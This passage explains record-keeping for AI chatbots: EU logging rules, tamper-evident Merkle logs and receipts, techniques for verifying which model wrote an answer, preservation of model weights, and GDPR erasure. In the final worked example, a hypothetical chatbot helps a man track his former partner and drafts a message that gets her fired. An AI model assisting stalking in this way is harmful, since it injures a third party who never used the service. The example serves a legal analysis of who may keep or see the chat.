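The AI Office's power to order companies to keep records may soon matter for images like Grok's. Since December 2 the AI Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent and lack adequate safeguards. The ban doesn't require logging, so a regulator trying to prove next summer that a company's safeguards failed in March will depend on what the company kept, unless the AI Office had ordered it to keep more. A victim can't use such an order to get her own record, because the AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the act.

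### Cost, security and small firms

Orders like these cost companies nothing until a regulator suspects something. A standing duty to keep records is a continuous expense, but it also preserves evidence of harms that nobody has noticed yet.

Storage is a small part of that price. If a hiring tool handles 50,000 applications in six months and stores 200 kilobytes for each, it needs 10 gigabytes, which costs about 20 cents a month at an ordinary cloud price of $20 per terabyte. Suppose a huge chatbot handles 3 billion exchanges a day, averaging 5 kilobytes of text. Six months of that comes to

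$$3 \times 10^9 \times 5\ \text{KB} \times 183 \approx 2{,}700\ \text{TB}$$

or about $55,000 a month. Images, audio and files would multiply the bill, and so would keeping everything quickly searchable. Still, a company with a billion users could afford it.

The larger cost is staff time. Someone must decide which events to record, protect the logs, find the right ones when a regulator asks and delete them on schedule. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, writes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. These difficulties are a fair argument for giving small firms help and time, and a reason to doubt that companies will keep six months of logs just because the law requires it.

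The EU responded to small firms' complaints by simplifying their technical paperwork, extending lower fine ceilings to somewhat larger companies and postponing the high-risk rules. It didn't change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. That was sensible, because an applicant wrongly rejected by a five-person vendor's tool loses as much as one wrongly rejected by a big company's product. The long exemption for older systems is harder to defend, since it covers large vendors as well as small ones, regardless of how hard logging would be for them.

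The security objection is stronger because stored transcripts can leak, and the harm falls on users who never asked the company to keep them. Companies can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by replacing names with codes, encrypting the records and limiting who can open them. An event log holds less private material, which is the best argument for the EU's approach, but it is much less useful to an injured person, who needs the text of the conversation.

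The objection is weaker for hiring, lending and similar decisions. An employer already holds the applicant's résumé, so storing it beside the score adds little risk, and the applicant has an obvious interest in the record. California's four-year rule is therefore a better model than the EU's for those decisions. Keeping every general chatbot conversation would expose too many people, but requiring companies to keep the full exchange once a user reports harm would add little burden. That requirement would have saved the pharmacy customer's record if she had complained within 30 days, but it would not help someone who, like her, was in hospital for eight weeks.

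## Cryptographic proof that a transcript has not been changed or removed

A company can obey a law to keep transcripts and still edit one before handing it over, or leave one out. The pharmacy's customer could detect an edit to her own chat if she had a hash of the original, but a hash of one file can't show whether other files are missing. Cryptographers have long known how to compute a single short hash for a whole log, which changes if anyone alters or removes an entry.

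### From one transcript to a signed log

The hash that the pharmacy sends its customer after the ibuprofen chat is a commitment, because it fixes what the transcript contains without revealing the text. A plain hash hides short texts badly, a weakness that Beshane (2026) notes in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*. A few hundred phrases like "Yes, that's safe" would cover many answers about painkillers, so a stranger who saw only the hash could hash each phrase and look for a match. The usual fix is a salt, a long random number $r$ that the software puts in front of the transcript $t$ before hashing:

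$$c = H(r \,\|\, t)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, and the double bar joins two pieces of data end to end. A stranger would have to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible if the salt is 32 random bytes. The customer keeps $c$ and the salt $r$. When the pharmacy later gives her a transcript, she hashes it with the salt and compares the result with $c$.

A hash chain extends this protection to many chats by including the previous result in each new hash:

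$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

If the pharmacy has 1,000 chats in its chain and changes chat 400, every value from $h_{400}$ to $h_{1000}$ changes, and anyone who wrote down $h_{1000}$ can detect the change. But checking is slow, because to show that chat 400 belongs in the chain, the pharmacy must also send the commitments for the 600 chats that followed it.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids most of this work by hashing in pairs. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this toy version uses two-digit numbers. It combines two numbers by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits. In this example, the commitments to four chats are 12, 47, 81 and 30, and the ibuprofen chat is the third.

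```
              66
            /    \
          65      53
         /  \    /  \
       12   47  81   30
```

The first pair gives $3 \times 12 + 7 \times 47 = 365$, or 65. The second gives $3 \times 81 + 7 \times 30 = 453$, or 53. Combining those gives $3 \times 65 + 7 \times 53 = 566$, or 66, which is the root of the tree.

To prove that the ibuprofen chat is in the log, the pharmacy sends the customer two numbers, 30 and 65. She already has 81, the commitment to her transcript. She combines 81 with 30 to get 53, then 65 with 53 to get 66, and compares that with the root the pharmacy published. She learns nothing about what the other three customers wrote. If the pharmacy had edited her transcript and its commitment had changed to 18, the same steps would give 43 instead of 66.

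The proof doesn't work if the pharmacy can swap one root for another, so it signs each root, together with the number of chats and the time, using a private key that only it holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The pharmacy then can't deny publishing that root unless it claims that someone stole its key.

The pharmacy must also be able to add chats to the log without changing the earlier entries. When a fifth chat arrives with the commitment 9, the new root is $3 \times 66 + 7 \times 9 = 261$, which reduces to 61. To prove that it only added a chat, the pharmacy reveals the 9. Anyone who kept the old root, 66, can combine it with 9 and check that the result is 61.

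If the pharmacy had instead removed the second chat before adding the new one, the log would again contain four chats, but its root would be 80. The pharmacy would then have signed two different roots for a four-chat log, and anyone with both signatures could prove that it had rewritten its records.

The toy arithmetic is easy to cheat because anyone can work backward to a number that fits. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 32-byte results.

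Each time the log doubles in size, the proof that a chat is in it grows by one hash. A log of four chats needs two hashes, and a log of eight needs three. Since $2^{30}$ is about 1.07 billion, a log of a billion chats needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 960 bytes, roughly the size of a 160-word email. A proof that chats were only added to the log can take up to 31 hashes for a billion chats.

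### Event logs and website certificates

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log of this kind and tests it on 80 million events from computer system logs. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 KB of data, while a hash chain would have needed about 800 MB. On one processor core, the software handled 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 if other hardware did the signing.

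The log was designed on the assumption that its operator might be dishonest, which fits the case of a developer facing a lawsuit. The design can't stop an operator from destroying records, but it lets other people find out.

Crosby and Wallach also showed how an operator could delete old records and prove that it had deleted nothing it was supposed to keep. Suppose each chat in the toy tree has a flag that is on if the pharmacy must keep the chat, and each pair has a flag that is on if either chat's flag is on. The hashes cover the flags too. If the first two chats' flags are off, the pharmacy can erase both chats and keep only their combined value, 65, and the pair's flag. It can still prove that the ibuprofen chat is in the log, and the pair's flag shows that it did not have to keep either erased chat.

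The flag would let a chatbot company delete most chats after 30 days without making every deletion look suspicious. But the software has to set the flag when it adds the chat, because changing the flag later would change the root. An expiry date would work well. If a customer reports an injury eight weeks later, the software would have to add a new entry.

The best-known system built on Merkle trees is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached, say, a bank's real website and not a copy. Companies and agencies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and an authority can mistakenly give someone else a certificate for the bank's site.

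Under *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, anyone can submit a certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp confirming that it has accepted the entry. Browsers can refuse certificates without this timestamp, so certificate authorities have a strong reason to log everything they issue. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they never requested.

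The logs revealed one such mistake in 2025. On September 3, Zhang (2025) reported in *Incident Report* that the Croatian authority Fina had issued several suspicious certificates, three of them still valid, for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up websites for internet users. Cloudflare counted twelve certificates issued without its permission between February 2024 and August 2025 (*Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025). It had no evidence that anyone had misused them. Fina blamed internal testing and a mistyped address, according to ICTbusiness' *Croatian Agency Created Havoc in DNS Services*.

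The evidence was public and Fina could not remove it, but about a year and a half passed between the first certificate and the report. Cloudflare learned about the certificates from outsiders and admitted that its own monitoring had fallen short. If a large internet company can overlook entries about its own service for that long, ordinary chatbot users can't be expected to check a log by hand.

Chat logs also can't be public in the way that certificate logs are, although their roots can be. And chatbot users have no independent software to reject answers that the company never logged, as browsers can do with unlogged certificates. A chat app could refuse to display an answer without a valid receipt, but the company that runs the model usually writes the app too.

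### How VCT handles a conversation

VCT, the system that Xing and colleagues propose, adapts these methods to conversations that branch, move between devices and get deleted. Each record contains one question and its answer, details of any uploaded files, the time, and settings such as the model's name and temperature. It also includes the hash of the previous record, so a conversation forms a hash chain.

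A VCT record has no field for hidden instructions or tool calls, so a record of the ibuprofen chat would omit the database lookup that may have caused the error, unless the pharmacy added it. The model's name in the record is also only the company's claim, and proving which model ran requires other methods.

When a user edits a question or asks for a new answer, VCT starts a new chain from that point and keeps the old one, so the replaced answer stays in the record. The last hash of each chain goes into a Merkle tree, whose root covers the whole conversation. The roots of all the user's conversations go into a second tree, whose root covers the account.

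After each exchange, the company's server signs the new account root and sends it to the user's device, with a proof that connects it to the previous root. The device checks the proof and adds the user's signature. It doesn't have to store the conversations. The latest root and the two signatures take up only 160 bytes. If the user dies, relatives who can unlock the phone could use them to check any history the company later produces.

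The joint signatures prevent either side from changing the history alone, so the company can't alter a chat before a trial and the user can't forge one to embarrass the company. This could also help developers. Character Technologies says Sewell Setzer rewrote some of its characters' replies, and a signed record of what the model originally wrote could have settled whether he did.

Signatures from both the user and the company don't protect third parties, though, because the two could agree to sign a false history. The security analysis of VCT does not cover such collusion. This could matter to someone like Suzanne Adams, who was killed by a ChatGPT user and never had an account.

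Deleting a conversation does not remove it from the account tree. VCT replaces its root with a new value:

$$\text{deleted root} = H(\text{deletion label} \,\|\, \text{old root} \,\|\, \text{time of deletion})$$

The company can then erase the text, but it keeps the old root and the time. If the user exported a complete copy before the deletion, she can recompute the old root from it and prove that her copy is genuine. The user's device also has to sign the account root that includes the deletion. In the newspapers' lawsuit, records like these would have helped distinguish the chats that users chose to delete from any that OpenAI removed on its own.

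The leftover hash may count as personal data under privacy law. If the chat was short, someone may also be able to recover it by guessing the text and checking each guess against the hash. VCT's settings include a one-time number that could serve as a salt if the company kept it secret, but the test records left that number out.

When someone uses two devices, a phone might add to a conversation that a laptop has just deleted. VCT therefore requires a device to fetch the latest account state before it deletes anything, and other devices must take note of the deletion before they add new exchanges.

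A dishonest company might also show the phone one history and the laptop another. To detect this, the devices bring themselves up to date and compare their signed roots over an encrypted connection. If the roots differ, the company's signatures prove that it gave the two devices different histories. A user with only one device cannot make this comparison.

VCT also lets users share part of a conversation. The selected exchanges go into a separate chain that both sides sign, so a recipient can check them without trusting a link on the company's server. But the new chain is not linked to the exchanges the user left out. In the Raine case, OpenAI complained that the family had quoted the chats selectively. The family could not have answered that complaint with a signed excerpt and would have needed the full conversation, checked against its root.

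### What the VCT tests measured

Xing and colleagues tested a prototype on one computer. The comparison below uses an account with 20 conversations and 100 exchanges, first with a few words in each exchange and then with about 21 KB.

| | Very short texts | Realistic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | About 7 KB | About 2.3 MB |
| Added security data | 20,896 bytes | 20,896 bytes |
| Storage overhead | 299% | 0.9% |
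| Time to add an exchange | Under 2 ms | About 9 ms |
| Time to merge changes from several devices | 4.4 ms | 58.3 ms |

The security data takes up about 209 bytes per exchange regardless of length, so the 0.9% overhead depends on the exchanges being long. At 5 KB each, which may be closer to an ordinary chat, the overhead would be about 4%, which is still small.

The timings don't include the network, disk storage or the model itself, and the largest test account had only 100 conversations. VCT passed all its security tests, but its designers wrote them. The prototype also omits a label, required by Certificate Transparency, that prevents anyone from passing off the hash of a pair as the hash of a single entry. VCT is a promising design, but nobody has yet tried it on a real chatbot service.

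### Receipts for decisions and logs for agents

A system can send an answer to the user before saving the record to disk, and a crash in between would destroy the record. Beshane built a system whose signed receipts show whether the record had been safely stored yet. It logs whether a set of rules allowed an AI request, and stores cryptographic commitments to the prompts instead of the prompts themselves.

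On an Apple M4 Pro computer, the software handled 27,193 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds, when it didn't wait for each record to be written to disk. Waiting reduced this to about 242 requests a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Putting 100,000 stored records under one signed root took 97 milliseconds.

Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer won't notice another 16 milliseconds. The lost capacity is a bigger problem, but not a prohibitive one. A chatbot with 3 billion exchanges a day handles about 35,000 a second on average, which would take roughly 145 such computers. Beshane rebuilt the system because the released code did not reproduce the performance reported in an earlier paper. That discrepancy is a reason to treat measurements from prototypes with some caution.

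*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a log for AI agents that run on a person's own computer. It handles about 400 actions a second, with a median delay under 1.3 milliseconds. In a log of 10,000 entries, a proof took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, as the doubling rule predicts.

PunkGo is meant to stop an agent from rewriting the record of its actions. It does not protect against a person with full control of the machine, who could stop the software and rebuild the log. That is acceptable if the owner wants the record for their own use. But if the agent has harmed someone else, the owner may have a motive to change the record.

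Several AI systems may also contribute to one accident. In Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026), each system signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. If the pharmacy's assistant cites a reply from the drug database and that reply later disappears, the citation shows that the reply is missing. Citations can't reveal influences outside the recorded channel, such as an instruction an employee gave over the phone.

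Even the size of a record can reveal something private, since an unusually long one might contain a medical scan or a doctor's notes. Kao (2026) avoids this in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* by reducing every event to the same number of fixed-length hashes. The full text still needs safe storage elsewhere.

### Deleted text, unlogged chats and double histories

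None of these systems can restore a deleted transcript, because nobody can turn a 32-byte hash back into a conversation. If the pharmacy erases the ibuprofen chat and the customer kept only the commitment, she can prove that a record existed but not what the assistant told her.

She is in a much better position if she also kept the text and the salt. A signed receipt that matches the text turns her exported chat from weak evidence into strong evidence, even if the pharmacy has deleted its own copy. Giving an injured user a receipt along with the text may therefore be the most useful thing a chatbot company could do for her, because she wouldn't have to rely on the company's storage.

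A commitment also can't show that the company logged every chat. If the software answers a question and never records it, the tree will still be consistent. The best remedy is to issue a receipt for every answer. A customer with a receipt can demand proof that her chat is in the log, and if the pharmacy can't produce that proof, the receipt is evidence against it. Laurie and colleagues likewise treat a certificate log's failure to produce such a proof as evidence against the log.

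Her app should check each receipt against the text on her screen. It can't check the hidden instructions, because she never sees them, so the pharmacy could record false ones. But the pharmacy would have to do so at the time of the chat, before it knew which of its many chats would end up in court, and that is much harder than editing a file after a complaint arrives.

The third weakness is that a company can keep two logs. It could show the customer a log that includes her chat and show a court one that omits it, and each would pass every check if checked separately. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest certificate log could do this and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

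Independent witnesses can reduce the need to trust the company that keeps the log. A witness, such as a university, a regulator or a competing company, keeps the last root it saw. When it receives a new root, it asks for proof that entries have only been added to the log since then, and then signs the new root. If apps and courts accept only roots that several witnesses have signed, a company can't maintain two logs without deceiving or recruiting those witnesses. Crosby and Wallach also mention the simpler method of printing the root somewhere public, such as a newspaper.

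Witnesses see only the roots, so users lose almost no privacy. For the same reason, a witness can't tell whether the chats under a root are complete or accurate.

### Checking 299 receipts

Receipts also make random checks possible. Suppose a company has secretly removed 1% of the entries in its log. An auditor picks users' receipts at random and asks the company to prove that each entry is still there. By the same calculation as in the simple ballot audit, checking 299 receipts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing entry, however large the log is. The receipts serve the same purpose as the paper ballots because the company can't change them.

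The auditor needs more receipts when a smaller share of entries is missing. If 0.1% are missing, the auditor needs 2,995 receipts. Random checks would probably miss a single deleted chat, but the person who had that chat can check for it with her own receipt.

The auditor should ask the company for the transcript as well as the hashes, or at least for a random part of the stored data. Otherwise, a company could keep all the hashes, delete the text and still pass every challenge. The company should also be able to answer with a deletion record that the user signed, so that ordinary deletions don't count against it.

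Many users will discard their receipts or lose the phone that held them. This does little harm if the losses are random. If only one user in 10,000 keeps receipts, a billion chats still leave about 100,000 with receipts to sample from.

The method fails if the receipts for most of the missing entries are also gone. Suppose 1% of entries are missing and their receipts are a tenth as likely to survive as other receipts, perhaps because the company targets users who have closed their accounts. About 0.1% of the surviving receipts will then belong to missing entries, and 299 checks will find one 26% of the time. If the company knows exactly which receipts no longer exist, it can remove those entries without risk of detection. Crosby and Wallach also note that a log is no longer tamper-evident once its operator knows which entries nobody will check.

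The app should therefore send a copy of each receipt to an independent auditor right after the chat, before anyone can tell which receipts will matter. A receipt takes about 200 bytes, so 10,000 fit in about 2 MB. Salting the hash keeps the auditor from learning anything about the text, though the auditor may still learn when and how often a person used the chatbot.

### Availability today

No major AI provider appears to give its users receipts of this kind, though the evidence is thin. Xing and colleagues write that existing platforms offer no reliable way to verify what a model wrote, in what context and when, but they are proposing a system to fill that gap and do not report surveying providers.

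Given the prototype measurements, overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle to issuing receipts. A company that issues them gives its users evidence they could use against it, and it can no longer say that a damaging screenshot might be fake. Some companies would accept that in return for protection against fake screenshots. Others probably won't issue receipts unless a regulator or a large customer insists. The pharmacy, for example, could require receipts in its contract with the developer. It could also start sending its own customers salted commitments without anyone's permission.

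## Experiments on proving which model produced an output

Even a record with a valid receipt can have been false when it was written. If the pharmacy pays for a large model but a smaller one answers, the log may still list the large one. The log may also omit the hidden instruction to suggest products the chain sells.

Some services run a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and 11 of the endpoints failed an identity check. Researchers had relied on 17 such services in 187 papers, according to *AEX* (2026). An earlier study, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that didn't fit the published model. These figures are weak evidence about developers that serve their own models.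 A mismatch isn't always fraud, either. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) observes that a company's routine changes can break the link between a model's name and what runs.

Identity checks of this kind send a service many questions and study the pattern of its answers, so they can't establish which model produced a single transcript. An investigator needs evidence from the computation itself to tie one answer to one model. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AgentProv* that a system prompt can change a model's text enough to make an honest company appear to be cheating. Their test looks at which tools a model calls instead, but it still wrongly flagged honest services 7% of the time when those services added system prompts.

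### Running the model again

An investigator can feed the original prompt and answer into the model together and check, token by token, whether the model would have produced that answer. This is faster than generating a new answer because the model can process all the tokens at once.

The numbers still may not match exactly, because computers round, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI chips add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt with the random draws turned off produced 80 different answers.

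*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing only the values that rounding disturbs least. Every 32 tokens, the company saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. A verifier later recomputes those values and counts how many differ substantially. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatches out of 128, below the cutoff of 38. Runs with an added hidden instruction had at least 67. One such instruction, much like the pharmacy's, told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when users asked about health. The method made no errors in tests on four open models, though the margin was small when a model ran at lower numerical precision.

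The fingerprint links a text to a model but doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A company could generate the answer with a cheap model, then run the advertised model over it once to compute a valid fingerprint.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by controlling the random draws. The company and the verifier share a seed, the starting number from which software generates its random numbers. For each possible token $i$, the verifier adds the model's score $z_i$ to a known random number $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$. The token with the highest total should be the one in the transcript. If the transcript has token $t$ and the verifier gets $v$, the discrepancy is

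$$(z_v + T g_v) - (z_t + T g_t)$$

The result was zero for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. Small discrepancies suggest rounding, while large or frequent ones suggest a different model or different settings. With only 300 tokens, the test almost perfectly detected a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) had been compressed to 4 bits each. A subtler way of saving memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The ibuprofen answer, at perhaps 200 tokens, would be too short to reveal such small changes.

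Rounding differences may not be inevitable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced results exactly on Nvidia chips, except with a few routines for compressed models. To reproduce a result, a verifier needs to know the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the company split the work among chips and how many requests it processed together at each step. The number of requests is a single figure per step, but a company can't supply it after someone is hurt unless it recorded it at the time.

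Re-running requires little extra work. TOPLOC adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token, and the shared-seed method adds no work for the company. Random checks also limit the verifier's work, as they do with receipts.

The main obstacle is that the verifier needs access to the weights, the full input (including hidden instructions) and, for the shared-seed method, the seed. Anyone can get the weights of an open model, but with a closed model the customer has to trust the developer or an expert the developer lets in.

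### Auditing a secret model

IMMACULATE, a system proposed by Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, lets an auditor check a model without seeing its weights. It works as follows:

1. The company publishes a hash of the model it claims to run.
2. For each answer, its server saves the model's scores at every token choice and sends the user a commitment to them.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After getting an answer, the auditor reveals who they are and demands a proof.
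4. The company runs the committed model at full precision, forces it to make the same token choices, and proves how far the new scores are from the saved ones.

Honest rounding produces few large differences. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens have one. The detection rates below are ranges across three sets of test questions:

| Claimed model | What the server ran instead | Answers flagged |
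|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 96–97% |
| LLaMA3-70B | Same model at 8-bit precision | 5.3–9.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Same model at 8-bit precision | 1.3–3.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Same model at 8-bit precision | 2.0–5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Same model at 8-bit precision | 3.0–10.3% |

A detection rate of 1% can be enough for an auditor who checks many answers. If a company cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the company, and about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance. A customer with a single suspicious answer would have a good chance of detecting that the company had used a much smaller model, but usually couldn't tell whether it had reduced the model's precision.

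Saving the scores slowed the servers by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, which is practical only because the auditor requests few proofs. The company may also delete the saved scores after a set time if nobody asks for an audit, so an audit could be impossible by the time a customer complains eight weeks later.

The prototype ran its proofs inside a protected Intel processor, so the auditor had to trust Intel, although the paper's abstract describes auditing "without trusted hardware". A purely mathematical proof could avoid this but would take much more computation. The method also assumes that the company can't recognize auditors and that it cheats to save money, so it doesn't cover a company that spends extra to change what users see. The proof starts from the user's prompt, so the design would have to be extended to handle hidden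 instructions.

In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), the company commits to its hidden instructions as well as its weights, then mathematically proves random pieces of the computation. One proof for a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. Under the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 6.6 times as much computation and still allow almost 20 false tokens in a 200-token answer, even though one is enough to change "unsafe" to "safe".

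It is harder to prove that a larger model produced an output. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, divided one run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 pieces and proved five of them in 21 minutes. Two of the five were fixed and three were chosen at random, so a single faulty piece among the other 161 had a 1.9% chance of being checked. They also note that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". A company could therefore commit to a small model and sell it as a large one, unless someone independent checks the model when the company registers it.

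### Hardware that signs what it ran

A trusted execution environment is protected hardware that encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read or change it. When the program starts, the chip hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a setup in which the model's weights can stay secret while the server software is public, so outsiders can check that the software correctly hashes whatever weights it loads.

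*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this idea to a public agency that uses a model to help score research proposals. Applicants want proof that the declared model and scoring rules judged their work, but the agency wants to keep the rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. For each proposal, the hardware would sign a bundle containing the output, the time, and hashes of the submitted file, the model and the complete input, including hidden instructions. Anyone with the bundle could compare it with a list of approved hashes the agency had published in advance.

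A bundle like this could show which model and instructions produced the ibuprofen answer. It would also reveal any later change to the recorded result of the drug lookup, if the software included that result in the hashed input. But the pharmacy would still need to keep the text of the input, and the signature wouldn't show that the database had returned the right page.

Bicakci designed this system but did not build or test it. The hardware exists, and Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much its protection slows models on a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection reduced the speed of well-configured models by about 1–3%, but could reduce speed by 30–40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

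This method can detect a swapped model, changed instructions or an output that someone edited afterward. For an answer that came from an unprotected server, it can show only that the bundle is missing. Users must trust the chip makers' keys and firmware, and whoever maintains the list of approved hashes. Bicakci recommends that an independent body maintain the list, since an agency that maintained its own would have a conflict of interest. Song adds that the approach depends on particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

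### Keeping the old models

A signature made on the day of the answer remains useful after the company retires the model, but re-running does not. A newer model has different weights, so its scores for an old answer reveal little about the model that wrote it. Even with a signed bundle, an expert needs the old model to find out why it gave a dangerous answer. Anthropic, for example, could restart Mythos 5 from the middle of a stored transcript only because it still had the model.

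Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models and the possibility that models have interests of their own, but do not include evidence for lawsuits. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi notes that the promise ends if the company does and suggests arranging for someone else to take over.

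A developer can keep a model's weights without letting outsiders use them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying users and, on request, through its API. It did not commit to doing this for every later model, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Weights alone may also not be enough for an exact re-run. When Cankaya compared two versions of Nvidia's software that were further apart than a minor update, the model's internal values differed by 1–5%. Anthropic's preservation promise covers the weights and a report on each retired model, but not the surrounding software or the system prompts.

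OpenAI has retired models from ChatGPT while keeping them available to developers through its API. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and several other models would leave ChatGPT on February 13, with no change to the API at that time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT on March 11 and also stayed in the API. An expert with API access can send a model new prompts but can't inspect its weights. OpenAI doesn't appear to have made a promise like Anthropic's about what happens to weights after a model leaves the API.

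Open models are less likely to be lost, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it. The vale.rocks blog post *AI model history is being lost* warns that companies may not save the small updates between major releases. If the ibuprofen answer came from one of those updates, an expert might have to test the nearest surviving version and could miss the fault.

### From test models to commercial services

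The re-running and auditing experiments used open models that the researchers ran themselves, apart from a small check Karvonen and colleagues made of companies hosting a Llama model. Large commercial services are more complicated. They may send some questions to a different model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, or have a small model draft text for a larger one to check. Karvonen and colleagues did not test their method on such drafting. Their results were weakest on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, a design that most leading models use, according to Cankaya. When they mixed different types of chip, they had trouble detecting when the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

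Nobody knows how often these tests would wrongly flag an honest commercial service. Guo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that IMMACULATE's false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 answers, because they had only thousands of honest answers to test. Finding no false alarms in 3,000 answers, for example, would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an honest company facing 3,000 audits a day would exceed the proposed limit of three flagged answers on about a third of days.

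A real company could also adapt to the tests. It might recognize auditors by their payment details, or run the advertised model only at temperature zero, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues say is easiest for outsiders to check. Ong and colleagues tested three added hidden instructions and expect minor edits to be much harder to detect. If the pharmacy had deleted one line telling the assistant to warn about drug interactions, the fingerprint might not have revealed the change.

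## Privacy law and the risk of re-identification

Re-running a model or suing over a bad answer requires a saved copy of the conversation. That copy may describe the illness, debts or marriage of the user or of someone who never used the chatbot. European law limits how long a company may keep it. Removing names gives users limited protection, because language models have become good at working out who wrote a text.

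### Erasure and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Its data minimization principle lets a company hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle lets the company keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. A company could keep every chat for the purpose of defending against possible lawsuits, but that purpose would justify keeping everything forever.

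Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure. A company must erase personal data "without undue delay" if, for example, it no longer needs them for the purpose for which it collected them, according to the UK's copy of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many US technology companies in Europe, lists the exceptions in its guide *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. The two that matter most for AI records allow a company to keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

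The first exception covers only obligations under EU or member-state law, so a US preservation order doesn't qualify. When the order in the newspapers' case covered European users, OpenAI presumably had to rely on the exception for legal claims, which has no such limit. Because no EU law requires a general chatbot to log its conversations, most disputes over a deleted chat will also depend on the legal-claims exception.

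### One deleted chat, step by step

Suppose a man in Dublin asks a chatbot to help him find his former partner, who has moved away. The chatbot shows him how to search her friends' posts and drafts an accusing message to her new employer. He sends it, and the employer fires her. On March 1 he deletes the chat and asks the company that runs the chatbot to erase its copy.

1. *Whose data is it?* The chat is his personal data, but the passages about her are also hers, although she has never used the chatbot.
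2. *Does he have grounds for erasure?* Almost certainly. The company kept the chat so that he could return to it, and he no longer wants to.
3. *Can the company refuse?* On March 1, probably not, because nobody has complained. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, considers the mere possibility of future proceedings too little under a similarly worded exception for sending data abroad. The company would have a better case if its safety systems had flagged the chat as stalking.
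4. *What if she complains on March 10?* If the chat still exists, the company may now keep what she needs for her claim. She can also insist on it. Article 18 lets a person have a company hold on to data about her that she needs for a legal claim, even if the company has no further use for them. The company must then set the data aside and use them for little else.
5. *Can she read the chat?* She has a right to a copy of the data about her, but not at the expense of his rights, so she may need a court order. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, held that a judge deciding whether to order such disclosure must weigh the interests of the people in the document. The judge must also consider whether a version without names would be enough.
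6. *When must the company finally erase it?* When her case ends, or when it becomes too late for her to bring one.

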